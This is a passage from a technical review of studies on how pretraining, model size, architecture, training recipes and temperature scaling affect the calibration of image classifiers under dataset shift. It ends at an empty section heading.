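Pretraining on either ImageNet or Places365, a collection of scene photographs, improved calibration by a similar amount. On CIFAR-10, a related measure that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy was 6.4 for the network trained from scratch, 2.9 after pretraining on ImageNet, and 3.1 after pretraining on Places365.

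These figures come from ordinary test sets, so they don't show what happens under shift. The copy trained from scratch also made 100 passes through the task's data, while the pretrained copy made only 10 or 20. Guo and colleagues had traced overconfidence to prolonged training, so part of the gain may come from the shorter training. The table also compares networks without temperature scaling, which can remove much of this kind of error on data like the training set.

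Hendrycks and colleagues did test the networks on images unlike their training data, such as random noise and pictures of textures. They measured how often a network was less confident about one of these images than about a familiar one, where guessing would give 50%. Pretraining raised this rate from 69.4% to 83.1% for networks trained on CIFAR-100, but only from 71.8% to 73.9% for those trained on Tiny ImageNet. Like the similar test on text classifiers, this doesn't measure calibration.

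### Eight tasks with natural shifts

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison under realistic shift. It covers eight tasks in which the test images differ from the training images for ordinary reasons, such as a new scanner or camera location.

| Task | Classes | Training images | Shifted test images |
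|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (Living17) | 17 | 37,570 photographs | 1,700 of other kinds of animal in the same classes |
| Varied things (Entity30) | 30 | Photographs of some kinds of thing | Other kinds in the same classes |
| Wildlife cameras (iCam) | 182 | 129,809 | 57,752 from other locations |
| Image style (DomainNet) | 345 | 217,630 photographs | 124,702 paintings, sketches, clip art and other drawings |
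| Breast density in mammograms (EMBED) | 4 | 169,758 from one scanner | 152,996, mostly in a different format from the same scanner, the rest from five others |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 129,732 | 25,000 from another collection |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 35,126 | 5,406 from two other collections |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 2 | 272,192 from three hospitals | 119,958 from two others |

For each task, Roschewitz and colleagues trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four pretrained models. The six ranged from MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, to ViT-Base, a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters. Among the pretrained models, DINOv2 and MAE had learned from unlabeled images, and CLIP and SigLIP from matching images with captions. For the four medical tasks, the researchers also fine-tuned BioMedCLIP, which had learned from 15 million biomedical images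 with captions.

They trained each model in five ways: ordinary training, label smoothing, entropy regularisation (a penalty on concentrated probabilities), both together, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. That makes 420 models, 240 from scratch and 180 fine-tuned, with one run for each combination.

The models from scratch also got help that the 2019 comparison didn't include. The baseline for the main comparison is their average calibration after ordinary training and a strong recalibration method called energy-based scaling. Unlike temperature scaling, this method gives each image its own temperature. It condenses the raw scores z for an image into one number, its energy, equal to −log(sum of exp(z)). On a calibration set, it fits one bell curve to the energies of images that the model got right, and another to those of images it got wrong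 plus some pictures unrelated to the task. The temperature is then

T(image) = T₀ − a × P₁(energy) + b × P₂(energy)

where T₀ is the ordinary temperature, P₁ and P₂ are the heights of the "right" and "wrong" curves at that energy, and a and b are fitted weights. An image whose energy is typical of right answers gets a lower temperature and therefore a higher confidence. The unrelated pictures were photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as there were ordinary calibration images.

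The fine-tuned models were substantially better calibrated than this baseline on shifted data, whichever recalibration method was applied to them. Roschewitz and colleagues plot the results for each dataset without giving the values, but report that the gain was larger in Brier score than in ECE. They attribute this partly to better classification, which also improves the Brier score. The ECE results are therefore better evidence about calibration.

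Most of these test sets are large enough that chance has little effect on ECE. The exceptions are Living17, where a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about 3.7 points with 15 bins, and one mammography scanner, which contributed only 498 images.

Roschewitz and colleagues measured accuracy but not the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is unclear whether the lower ECE came from lower confidence on shifted images or from fewer mistakes.

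In some tasks, the shifted images may also not have been new to the pretrained models. Living17 and Entity30 consist of ImageNet pictures, and MAE was pretrained on ImageNet, so it had probably seen the supposedly unfamiliar kinds of animal before, though without labels. The medical tasks are a cleaner test because general photograph collections contain few mammograms or tissue slides, although BioMedCLIP may have seen similar images.

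### Pretraining doesn't replace recalibration

Recalibration still helped the pretrained models a good deal. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on familiar images plus the texture photographs, gave the best average of familiar and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues set the target for each texture photograph to equal probabilities for all classes, which raises the fitted temperature. The higher temperature lowers confidence on both familiar and shifted images, which improved calibration under shift but worsened it on familiar images in several tasks.

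Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation halved the ECE of scratch-trained models on shifted Living17 and Entity30 images and gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks. After recalibration, no training method consistently beat ordinary training. The recalibrated baseline is therefore useful, because comparing pretrained models with scratch-trained ones that had neither regularisation nor recalibration would have exaggerated the benefit of pretraining.

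### Is it the pretraining or the size?

The pretrained models were also larger than most of the scratch-trained ones, so size could have explained their better calibration. To check this, Roschewitz and colleagues plotted calibration against size for the scratch-trained models and found that larger models tended to be worse calibrated, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments. They then compared a ViT-Base trained from scratch with one initialized from DINOv2's weights. The pretrained one was better calibrated, and they concluded that the improvement came from pretraining, not size.

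This conclusion rests on one pretrained model and one scratch-trained counterpart. The comparison is good evidence that size alone does not make a network well calibrated, since the ViT-Base trained from scratch was just as large. It is less clear how much of the difference would remain with another architecture, because vision transformers usually learn poorly from small datasets, so pretraining is especially likely to help ViT-Base. The trend among the six scratch-trained models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they differ in architecture as well as size.

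The experiment also doesn't show whether a large pretrained model is better calibrated than a small pretrained one. Minderer and colleagues found that, among recent image models, calibration under shift improves with size. Both results could be right if extra parameters help only when there is enough pretraining data.

### Satellite images and the choice of pretraining data

If pretraining helps because the model has already seen similar material, a model for satellite images should benefit most from pretraining on satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) tested this with 16 encoders. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Eight of the 16 were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline that applies filters without any pretraining. The researchers froze the encoders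 and trained only a linear classifier on top of each.

They used four sets of satellite and aerial images and added three kinds of synthetic damage (cloud with shadow, sensor noise, and motion blur), each at five severities. The table shows average ECE in points on clean images and at the middle severity.

| Encoders | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Cloud | Sensor noise | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
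| Pretrained on satellite or aerial images (8) | 84.7% | 3.4 | 40 | 69 | 17 |
| Pretrained on ordinary photographs (7) | 83.9% | 3.8 | 24 | 43 | 7 |
| No pretraining (1) | 73.9% | 3.9 | 65 | 92 | 17 |

On clean images, calibration doesn't clearly differ between the groups. Three of the four test sets have only about 1,000 images, so a difference of two or three points of ECE could be due to chance. Every encoder became worse calibrated when the images were damaged, and the satellite group had a higher ECE than the photograph group in all 15 combinations of damage and severity. Nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence. The satellite encoders were also slightly less accurate on average than the others on damaged images.

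Comparison with the baseline suggests that some pretraining is better than none under cloud and noise, but not under blur, where the baseline did as well as the satellite group. However, the baseline can't stand in for a network trained from scratch, because its filters were never trained on the task.

Encoders within each group also differed widely. Under cloud of middle severity, the satellite encoder Panopticon had an ECE of 23, slightly better than the photograph group's average, while Prithvi, another satellite encoder, had 59. Swin-Tiny, a small transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs, had the lowest ECE, at 9.

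Lehmann and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which is that a classifier's confidence is unlikely to fall much if its inputs hardly change. They compared each encoder's internal representations of clean and damaged images, using a similarity score that is 1 when their arrangement doesn't change. The average was 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the others, but the satellite encoders lost just as much accuracy. Among the satellite encoders, 14% of test images got wrong answers with over 90% confidence even though their representations had moved more than most, compared with 6% for the others. This evidence is correlational, and Panopticon doesn't fit it. Its representations were about as stable as the satellite average, yet it was the least overconfident of all the encoders.

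Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted only on clean images, didn't help. Under cloud, the satellite group's ECE rose from 40.0 to 40.3 and the photograph group's from 24.1 to 25.1. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but raised ECE on clean images from 3.6 to 10.8. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off with texture photographs.

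Lehmann and colleagues don't blame satellite pretraining itself, because the two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. Developers who pretrain on photographs often blur the pictures and change their colours during training, while those who pretrain on satellite images mostly crop, flip or mask them. The photograph encoders may therefore have been trained on more images with this kind of damage. Lehmann and colleagues didn't fine-tune the encoders, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned all their pretrained models, so the two studies can't be compared directly.

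Other studies of satellite images measure accuracy, with similarly mixed results. *GeoCrossBench* (2025) reports that the best satellite models don't outperform general ones such as DINOv3 on familiar data. According to *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026), pretraining on satellite images matters most for small man-made objects. None of the 152 papers on satellite models that Lehmann and colleagues checked reported a calibration measure.

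Matching the subject of the pretraining data to the task therefore does not guarantee better calibration under shift. None of these studies shows which data would be best, because that would require comparing encoders of the same architecture and size, pretrained in the same way on different collections. The satellite study includes three pairs of encoders that share a design and differ in size. Under cloud of middle severity, the larger encoder had the lower ECE in the two pairs pretrained on photographs (21 against 28 for ViT-Large and ViT-Base, and 27 against 30 for ResNet-50 and ResNet-18). In the pair pretrained on satellite images, OlmoEarth, the larger encoder had the higher ECE (44 against 34), even though it was more accurate on clean images.

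## In image classifiers, does model family or model size explain calibration under shift?

The satellite study had only three pairs of encoders that shared a design, too few to show the effect of size. Minderer and colleagues evaluated 180 image models from 16 families on 79 test sets: ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, and 75 versions of ImageNet-C, one for each type and severity of image corruption. Their main comparison covers seven families, which differ in much more than size.

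| Family | Design | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | Large labelled collections |
| MLP-Mixer | Plain layers that mix patches | Large labelled collections |
| BiT | Convolutional (ResNet) | Large labelled collections |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | Social media pictures, with hashtags as labels |
| SimCLR | Convolutional (ResNet) | Unlabelled pictures |
| CLIP | One ResNet and one ViT | Pictures with captions |
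| AlexNet | Convolutional, from 2012 | None |

A convolutional network slides small filters over a picture, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches and can combine information from all of them from the first layer. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but mixes them with ordinary layers of weights. Every family except CLIP had its final training on ImageNet. CLIP had no training on the task and picks the class name that best matches the picture, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

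### Larger models on clean and damaged pictures

On clean ImageNet images, larger members of most families are more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. In one pair of ViTs, the larger model misclassified 11.8% of images and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.7 points, while the smaller misclassified 19.4% and had an ECE of 1.0. BiT-R152x4, which has 37 times as many parameters as BiT-R50x1, has an error rate 8 points lower and an ECE 0.9 points higher. Guo and colleagues saw calibration worsen with size in 2017, but the effect is small in these models. ResNeXt-WSL is the exception, because its larger models are both more accurate and better calibrated.

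The trend within families is clear only after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues fitted the temperature on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested on the other 40,000. Before scaling, the ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT families overlapped because some models were overconfident on average and others underconfident.

Error and ECE both rose as the images were more heavily damaged, but more slowly for larger models. At high severities the effect of size reversed, and the larger models in most families were better calibrated. This was clearest after temperature scaling. ViT and MLP-Mixer lost calibration more slowly than the other families, with or without temperature scaling.

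Much of the benefit of size here seems to be higher accuracy. On damaged pictures, small and large models in the three best families differed much less in ECE than in error rate. Most models are overconfident on damaged pictures, so the small models' confidence must have fallen almost as much as their accuracy. The larger models lost less accuracy, so a smaller drop in confidence was enough to match it.

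Bias in the ECE estimate may add a little to the reversal. With 100 bins of 400 pictures each, a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time could have an ECE of up to 2 points by chance, against up to 1.2 for one that is right 90% of the time. On badly damaged pictures, the smaller model's accuracy is often nearer 50%, so chance may inflate its ECE more. The same bias favours the larger, more accurate model on clean pictures, so its slight disadvantage there is, if anything, understated. ImageNet-A has only enough pictures for 75 per bin, so chance could produce an ECE of up to about 4.6 points.

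Minderer and colleagues also asked which model a user should prefer when one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. They considered a user, like the clinic with its scans, who incurs a penalty for each wrong prediction accepted and a fixed penalty for each prediction rejected. In every family they tested, the more accurate model had the lower overall penalty as long as the user rejected no more than about 70% of predictions. For such a user, a one-point difference in ECE matters less than a difference of several points in accuracy.

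### Each family has its own curve

Size explains differences in calibration within a family but not between families. At any given accuracy, ViT models are better calibrated than BiT models. Enlarging a BiT model makes it more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, so it does not close the gap with ViT.

Something similar holds across all the shifted test sets. For some families, ResNeXt-WSL among them, a simple formula fits well:

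ECE = a × (classification error)^k

When k is above 1, ECE grows faster than the error rate. With k at 1.5, doubling the error multiplies ECE by about 2.8. Some link between ECE and error is unavoidable, since random noise in a model's scores increases both. But a and k differ consistently between model families, so the family determines how much calibration error comes with a given error rate. The error rate itself, on a given test set, depends on the model's size and the severity of the shift.

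Model families also differ in how much data they were pretrained on, so Minderer and colleagues varied the amount for BiT. The table shows ECE in points after temperature scaling.

| Pretraining images | BiT-R50x1 (25.5 million parameters) | BiT-R101x3 (387.9 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 1.85 | 2.72 |
| 12.8 million | 1.82 | 3.11 |
| 300 million | 1.85 | 2.36 |

The smaller model's ECE hardly changes, while the larger model's rises and then falls. More data made the models more accurate, especially the larger ones. When the researchers trained further BiT models with a fixed number of pretraining steps, the number of images again had no consistent effect on calibration. Longer pretraining had a slight effect. It cut BiT-R101x3's error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9 to 2.8, the same tradeoff seen with larger models. With any of the three collections,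 BiT's combined accuracy and calibration remained better than SimCLR's and worse than those of ViT and MLP-Mixer.

All of these figures come from ordinary ImageNet pictures, so they show that more pretraining data doesn't improve BiT's calibration on familiar data, but not what it does under shift. They are also close to the limit of what ECE can detect. With this binning, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 80% of the time could have an ECE of up to 1.6 points, so a small benefit in the smaller model would be hard to see.

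### Fine-tuned models on unseen styles

Naganuma and colleagues varied pretraining data and tested the models under shift. They took their 100 pretrained models from timm, a public library of image models, fine-tuned each one on several styles or sources of picture, and tested it on one they had held out. They held out art for PACS and for OfficeHome (15,588 pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes), clip art for DomainNet, one of the four photo collections that make up VLCS (10,729 photographs in five classes), and one hospital for Camelyon17. They chose each model's learning rate and weight decay by its accuracy on the styles or sources used for fine-tuning, since someone preparing for an unknown one would have no pictures from it to test on.

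ECE on the held-out data fell almost in a straight line as size grew on a logarithmic scale:

ECE ≈ a − b × log(number of parameters)

Under this pattern, each doubling of model size lowers ECE by about the same number of points, so going from 25 to 50 million parameters lowers it about as much as going from 250 to 500 million. The line has to flatten eventually because ECE can't go below zero. Naganuma and colleagues show the ECE values only in plots, so there is no published value for the slope b. They repeated the measurement with adaptive calibration error and got nearly the same values.

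Several families don't fit this pattern. VGG, a convolutional design from 2015, has 133 to 144 million parameters but classifies only 69% to 72% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The larger of the two MLP-Mixers (208 million parameters) is 72.1% accurate on ImageNet, while the smaller (60 million) is 76.6% accurate. In both families, extra parameters improved accuracy little or not at all, and they didn't improve calibration either. EfficientNets are convolutional networks that an automated search designed to do well on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, they were less accurate and worse calibrated on the held-out styles than their ImageNet scores would suggest, and Naganuma and colleagues suspect that the search had fitted them too closely to ImageNet. In three zero-shot CLIP models, ECE rose with size.

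The trend was also harder to see on easy tests. On Camelyon17, every model was over 90% accurate and had an ECE near zero. The results also differed when the held-out style was photographs in PACS or product pictures in OfficeHome. On the product pictures, the largest ConvNeXt (a convolutional family from 2022) did worse than smaller ones. Naganuma and colleagues attributed this to accuracy having little room left to rise.

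For some of the models, they list accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Parameters | PACS, familiar styles | PACS, art | OfficeHome, art | VLCS, held-out collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 96.5% | 82.8% | 60.5% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 million | 96.5% | 89.2% | 65.4% | 73.7% |
| ViT-small | 22.1 million | 94.7% | 84.9% | 63.9% | 77.7% |
| ViT-base | 86.6 million | 95.7% | 87.0% | 69.9% | 77.7% |
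| ConvNeXt-small | 50.2 million | 97.7% | 92.6% | 76.2% | 79.6% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 88.6 million | 97.8% | 93.5% | 77.2% | 77.9% |

On the familiar PACS styles, the two ResNets are equally accurate, but on art the larger one is 6.4 points more accurate. If both were equally confident on art, and overconfident, the larger one's signed gap would be 6.4 points smaller even if its confidence had not responded to the shift at all. Naganuma and colleagues infer that size and pretraining data reduce overconfidence on art. They link this to a theoretical result that a classifier which stays calibrated across several domains has learned features that hold in all of them. Their measurements fit that explanation, but they fit a gain in accuracy alone equally well. Reporting mean confidence would have distinguished the two explanations.

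The held-out style isn't always harder, either. On DomainNet, ResNet-50 correctly classified 52.1% of pictures in the familiar styles, which include very rough sketches, and 57.0% of the held-out clip art. A low ECE on the clip art therefore doesn't show that a model stays calibrated when its accuracy falls.

Naganuma and colleagues also give a theorem in support of scale. With infinite data, ECE goes to zero as the model's loss does. The proof splits the loss into the unavoidable uncertainty in the labels and the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Neither can be negative, so if the loss is near zero, both must be near zero too. But a model with near-zero loss is right, and almost certain, about nearly everything, and the theorem covers only data like the training data. It doesn't explain why a model with an error rate of 10% or 30% on a new style should be calibrated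 there.

### Why the two studies disagree about pretraining data

Naganuma and colleagues pretrained the same architectures on about 1.4 million images and on 12 to 14 million, and found lower ECE on the held-out styles with the larger pretraining sets. Minderer and colleagues found no consistent effect of pretraining set size over a more than 200-fold range.

The most important difference is the test data. Extra pretraining images can include paintings, cartoons and odd angles that the fine-tuning data lack, which helps when the test images are PACS art but does little when they are more ImageNet photographs.

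The fine-tuning data differ as well. Minderer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet itself, so even the BiT model with the least pretraining had learned from more than a million pictures like the test pictures. PACS has fewer than 10,000 pictures, so a model fine-tuned on it depends far more on its pretraining. Fine-tuning also ran for 5,000 steps of 32 pictures each on every dataset, which is at least 16 passes through the PACS training pictures but well under one pass through those of DomainNet.

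Temperature scaling accounts for some of the disagreement. Minderer and colleagues used it to remove average overconfidence. Naganuma and colleagues describe no recalibration, so their ECE includes any such overconfidence. If more pretraining data lowers a model's confidence evenly, temperature scaling would hide the benefit. Scaling can't be the whole explanation, though, since Minderer and colleagues found no consistent effect before scaling either.

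More pretraining data raised accuracy in both studies, but accuracy varied much more across models in the second, from 60.5% to 77.2% on OfficeHome art even among the six in the table. Among overconfident models, that much variation in accuracy produces large differences in ECE by itself. The BiT test also covers one convolutional family, whereas Naganuma and colleagues made their targeted comparisons with ConvNeXt and ViT models.

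The two results can both be right, because more pretraining data may not improve calibration on familiar images but still improve it on unfamiliar ones, mainly by keeping accuracy up. A direct test would be to measure the ECE of BiT models with different pretraining data on ImageNet-C, before and after temperature scaling.

### Architecture or training recipe?

Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture is a major determinant of calibration, because neither size nor the amount of pretraining explained the gaps between families. They noted that the two best-calibrated families, ViT and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolutions, and speculated that convolutional networks do worse partly because of their built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. But each family also has its own training recipe (the loss, data augmentation, optimiser and length of training) and usually its own pretraining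 data, so these differences could also explain the gaps.

Minderer and colleagues' own results show that how a model is trained matters. BiT and SimCLR are both ResNets, yet at a given accuracy SimCLR, which learned from unlabelled pictures, is worse calibrated. Results for MLP-Mixer also differed between studies. Minderer and colleagues tested versions pretrained on 300 million images or more, which were among their best calibrated models. Naganuma and colleagues tested versions pretrained on about 14 million images, including one the same size as a model in the first study (about 60 million parameters), and found that the family didn't benefit from scale as others did. The two studies also used different tests, so pretraining data may not be the whole reason, but the architecture alone clearly didn't guarantee good calibration.

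Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, tried to compare architectures more fairly. Most earlier comparisons, including that of Minderer and colleagues, had set ViTs against ResNets, an older design that is usually trained with a less advanced recipe. Vishniakov and colleagues instead compared ConvNeXt-Base, which has 89 million parameters, with a ViT that has 87 million. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned on ImageNet, where both reached 85.5% accuracy. ConvNeXt had the lower ECE on ImageNet, and the two were about level on the drawings and cartoons of ImageNet-R. Across other sizes, from 22 to 632 million parameters, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE in most pairs. A convolutional network can therefore be at least as well calibrated as a transformer, which is evidence against the idea that convolution causes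 poor calibration.

Vishniakov and colleagues also tested CLIP versions of the same two architectures, pretrained on 400 million captioned web images. Both CLIP models were overconfident on ImageNet and ImageNet-R, with a higher ECE than the ordinary versions on both, even though they were more accurate on ImageNet-R. Changing the training made more difference than changing the architecture, and the researchers suggest that training data and objectives may be the stronger influence. But the CLIP models differ from the others in three ways at once: their data, their objective, and the lack of any fine-tuning on ImageNet. The study also measured confidence without temperature scaling, which might remove much of the gap.

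Minderer and colleagues had found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. Vishniakov and colleagues think their result differs because the earlier study used OpenAI's original models, while they used OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on different data. If so, knowing that a model is a CLIP model isn't enough to predict its calibration.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested many more models, 523 classifiers from two public libraries, but only on ordinary ImageNet pictures, without shift. Across all the models, ECE, computed with 15 bins, had almost no correlation with the number of parameters or with accuracy. Within single families the correlation was usually strong, but its direction varied. ECE got worse with size in DLA, a convolutional family, and better in XCiT, a transformer family.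 Whether larger models appear worse calibrated on familiar data therefore depends on which families a study includes.

A subset of ViTs had the lowest ECE of all the models at every size, both before and after temperature scaling. Many other ViTs with the same basic design but different training recipes did not do as well, even though some of those recipes used similar amounts of data and strong augmentation. Galil and colleagues examined the training settings and found no clear explanation. The less successful ViTs include models by Hugo Touvron and colleagues, who also developed the ViT that Vishniakov and colleagues compared with ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt may have won that comparison partly because the ViT came from a training recipe that produces less well-calibrated models.

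The best calibrated ViT tested on ImageNet was also one of the smallest. ViT-Tiny, which has about 6 million parameters, had an ECE of 0.54 points, low enough that a perfectly calibrated model could get the same score by chance. So a model doesn't need to be large to be well calibrated on familiar images. But the results on ImageNet-C suggest that such a small model would lose calibration faster than a larger one on damaged images.

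Galil and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the training recipe by comparing pairs of models that shared an architecture and differed in one feature of their training. Knowledge distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's probabilities, improved ECE more than pretraining on a larger dataset did. It often helped even when the teacher was much worse calibrated than the trained student.

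Naganuma and colleagues made similar comparisons under shift. Newer recipes with more augmentation and longer training raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to as much as 81.2%, but they didn't always improve its ECE on the held-out styles, and several lowered its accuracy there. Among ViTs of equal size, ordinary supervised pretraining gave better calibration than DINO and MAE, two methods that learn from unlabelled images. The effect of weight decay during fine-tuning is less clear, because they write in one place that stronger weight decay improved ECE while lowering accuracy on three of the datasets, and in another that the same plot shows no clear trend.

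These comparisons show that changing the training recipe can change calibration even when the architecture stays fixed. To test the effect of architecture, one would train several architectures with each of several recipes on the same pretraining data, then measure their calibration under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues came closest by training six architectures in the same five ways, but they used no pretraining, and the architectures differed in size as well as design. The advantage of ViT and MLP-Mixer on corrupted images is well documented for the models that Minderer and colleagues tested in 2021, but how much of it comes from the architecture is still unknown.

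## Are newer image models robust, or do they start out underconfident?

Minderer and colleagues tested the image models of 2021 and found that the most accurate families were also among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three models from around 2022 with three older ones to see whether that held for later designs.

| Model | Group | Design | Pretraining before ImageNet |
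|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | Newer | Convolutional | Larger ImageNet, with labels |
| BEiT-Base | Newer | Transformer | Larger ImageNet, first without labels and then with them |
| EVA-Small | Newer | Transformer | Larger ImageNet, without labels |
| ViT-Base | Older | Transformer | Larger ImageNet, with labels |
| Swin-S3-Base | Older | Transformer | None |
| ResNet-50 | Older | Convolutional | None |

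BEiT and EVA learned from unlabelled images by predicting their hidden parts. Swin is a transformer that combines information within small windows of the image. All six models finished their training on ImageNet.

On 45,000 ordinary ImageNet images, ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points, while ViT was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8 points. The newer models were underconfident, and as a group they were more accurate but worse calibrated than the older ones.

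Hekler and colleagues then tested the models on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, and 95 sets of corrupted images from ImageNet-C (19 types of corruption at five severity levels each).

| Test | ECE of older models | ECE of newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points | Fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points |
| ImageNet-C | Rose with severity | Fell with severity |
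| ImageNet-A | Rose sharply | Changed little; ConvNeXt's fell slightly |

The newer models made more mistakes on all of these tests than on ordinary pictures, so it is odd that their calibration improved.

### How underconfidence hides the effect of a shift

Suppose a model is 86% accurate on familiar pictures with a mean confidence of 77%, a signed gap of −9 points. A shift then lowers accuracy by 20 points but confidence by only 12. This moves the gap 8 points toward overconfidence, but because the model started out underconfident, the gap ends at −1 and the model looks almost perfectly calibrated.

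Suppose temperature scaling first raises the model's confidence on familiar pictures to 86%. If confidence again falls by 12 points, the model ends up 8 points overconfident.

| | Accuracy | Confidence, unscaled | Gap, unscaled | Confidence, scaled | Gap, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pictures | 86% | 77% | −9 | 86% | 0 |
| Shifted pictures | 66% | 65% | −1 | 74% | +8 |

The model responds to the shift in the same way in both cases. The unscaled version does better on the shifted pictures because its initial underconfidence happens to roughly cancel the overconfidence that the shift adds. A milder shift would leave it underconfident, and a more severe one would make it overconfident. Hekler and colleagues explain their falling ECEs the same way.

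In this example, temperature scaling does harm whenever the shift raises the gap by more than 4.5 points, which is half of the initial underconfidence. Scaling helps a model that starts out overconfident, because it lowers the model's confidence before the shift makes the overconfidence worse. If the gap starts at +4, the same shift takes it to +12 without scaling and +8 with it.

The results for temperature scaling largely fit this arithmetic. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 points to 1.6 and ViT's from 3.8 to 2.1. It also helped ConvNeXt on ImageNetV2, a mild shift, but Hekler and colleagues found that it raised ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-A. Scaling worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNetV2. On damaged pictures, it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and by 3.4 at severity 5, and three recalibration methods more elaborate than scaling also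 worsened its calibration there. Recalibration helped ResNet and ViT, which were overconfident under shift, on both ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A.

Hekler and colleagues describe ConvNeXt as still underconfident under severe shift, including on real photographs. If so, temperature scaling should have helped it on ImageNet-A. The likely reason it didn't is that temperature scaling raises some confidences more than others. Suppose a model spreads the probability left over from its top answer evenly across the other 999 ImageNet classes. A temperature of 0.8 then raises a confidence of 90% to 99%, but a confidence of 50% to 85%. Hard images produce more middling confidences, so scaling can add far more confidence on shifted data than on the data used to fit the temperature. Real models don't spread their probability so evenly, but label smoothing pushes them in that direction.

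An engineer who expects severe shifts might therefore leave an underconfident model unscaled. But the model would remain underconfident on familiar data, so a clinic that accepts only readings with at least 90% confidence would send its physicians many scans that the model had read correctly.

### Does the shift itself add less overconfidence?

A newer model could both start underconfident and respond well to a shift, since these are separate properties. Hekler and colleagues report that the newer models moved only slightly towards overconfidence under shift, while the older models moved much more. They also found that after recalibration had removed the initial underconfidence, the newer models generally had a lower ECE than the older ones on severely shifted data. This is better evidence of robustness than the falling ECEs.

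The ImageNetV2 results are much weaker evidence that newer models are more robust. If the newer models were still underconfident there and the older ones were overconfident before and after the shift, the shift raised confidence relative to accuracy by about 2.2 to 3.7 points in the newer models and 1.6 to 5.1 points in the older ones. These ranges overlap, so the main difference between the groups may be their calibration before the shift.

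The two groups also differ in pretraining. All three newer models were pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, but among the older models only ViT was. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) provides a closer comparison because it tested ConvNeXt and Swin both with and without this pretraining. The table gives ECE in points, with accuracy in brackets. ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches of the ImageNet classes.

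| Model | Extra pretraining | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | Yes | 2.9 (85.5%) | 2.9 (75.4%) | 2.6 (62.5%) | 8.3 (52.6%) | 8.9 (48.6%) |
| ConvNeXt-Base | No | 3.3 (83.7%) | 5.6 (73.7%) | 8.2 (51.7%) | 22.6 (35.8%) | 22.8 (38.3%) |
| Swin-Base | Yes | 8.5 (84.8%) | 5.1 (75.1%) | 2.1 (59.8%) | 8.6 (49.9%) | 7.5 (45.4%) |
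| Swin-Base | No | 5.1 (83.1%) | 5.3 (72.1%) | 8.7 (47.2%) | 20.4 (34.4%) | 22.8 (32.6%) |

The two ConvNeXts have almost the same ECE on ordinary pictures, so their starting points can't explain much of the difference on ImageNet-A. The one without extra pretraining was at most 3.3 points overconfident on ordinary pictures and about 22.6 points overconfident on ImageNet-A, so the shift added at least 19 points. The pretrained one was at most 2.9 points underconfident on ordinary pictures and at most 8.3 points overconfident on ImageNet-A, so the shift added at most about 11 points. Pretraining therefore reduced the overconfidence caused by the shift.

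Differences in accuracy alone could explain this reduction, and also the benefit of size that Naganuma and colleagues reported. On ImageNet-A, the ConvNeXt without extra pretraining lost 48 points of accuracy and the pretrained one lost 33. If confidence fell by 25 points in both, which is consistent with the ECE figures, their signed gaps would grow by 23 and 8 points. Hekler and colleagues have published their models' outputs, so anyone could calculate how far confidence fell in each of the six.

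Vishniakov and colleagues tested five sizes of ConvNeXt, from 29 million to 350 million parameters, without temperature scaling. From the smallest to the largest, ECE rose from 2.1 to 3.1 points on ImageNet but fell from 7.3 to 2.3 on the drawings and cartoons of ImageNet-R. Underconfidence that increases with model size could produce both trends. But it can't be the only reason larger models are better calibrated under shift, because Minderer and colleagues saw that advantage most clearly after temperature scaling.

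### The same design can start in different places

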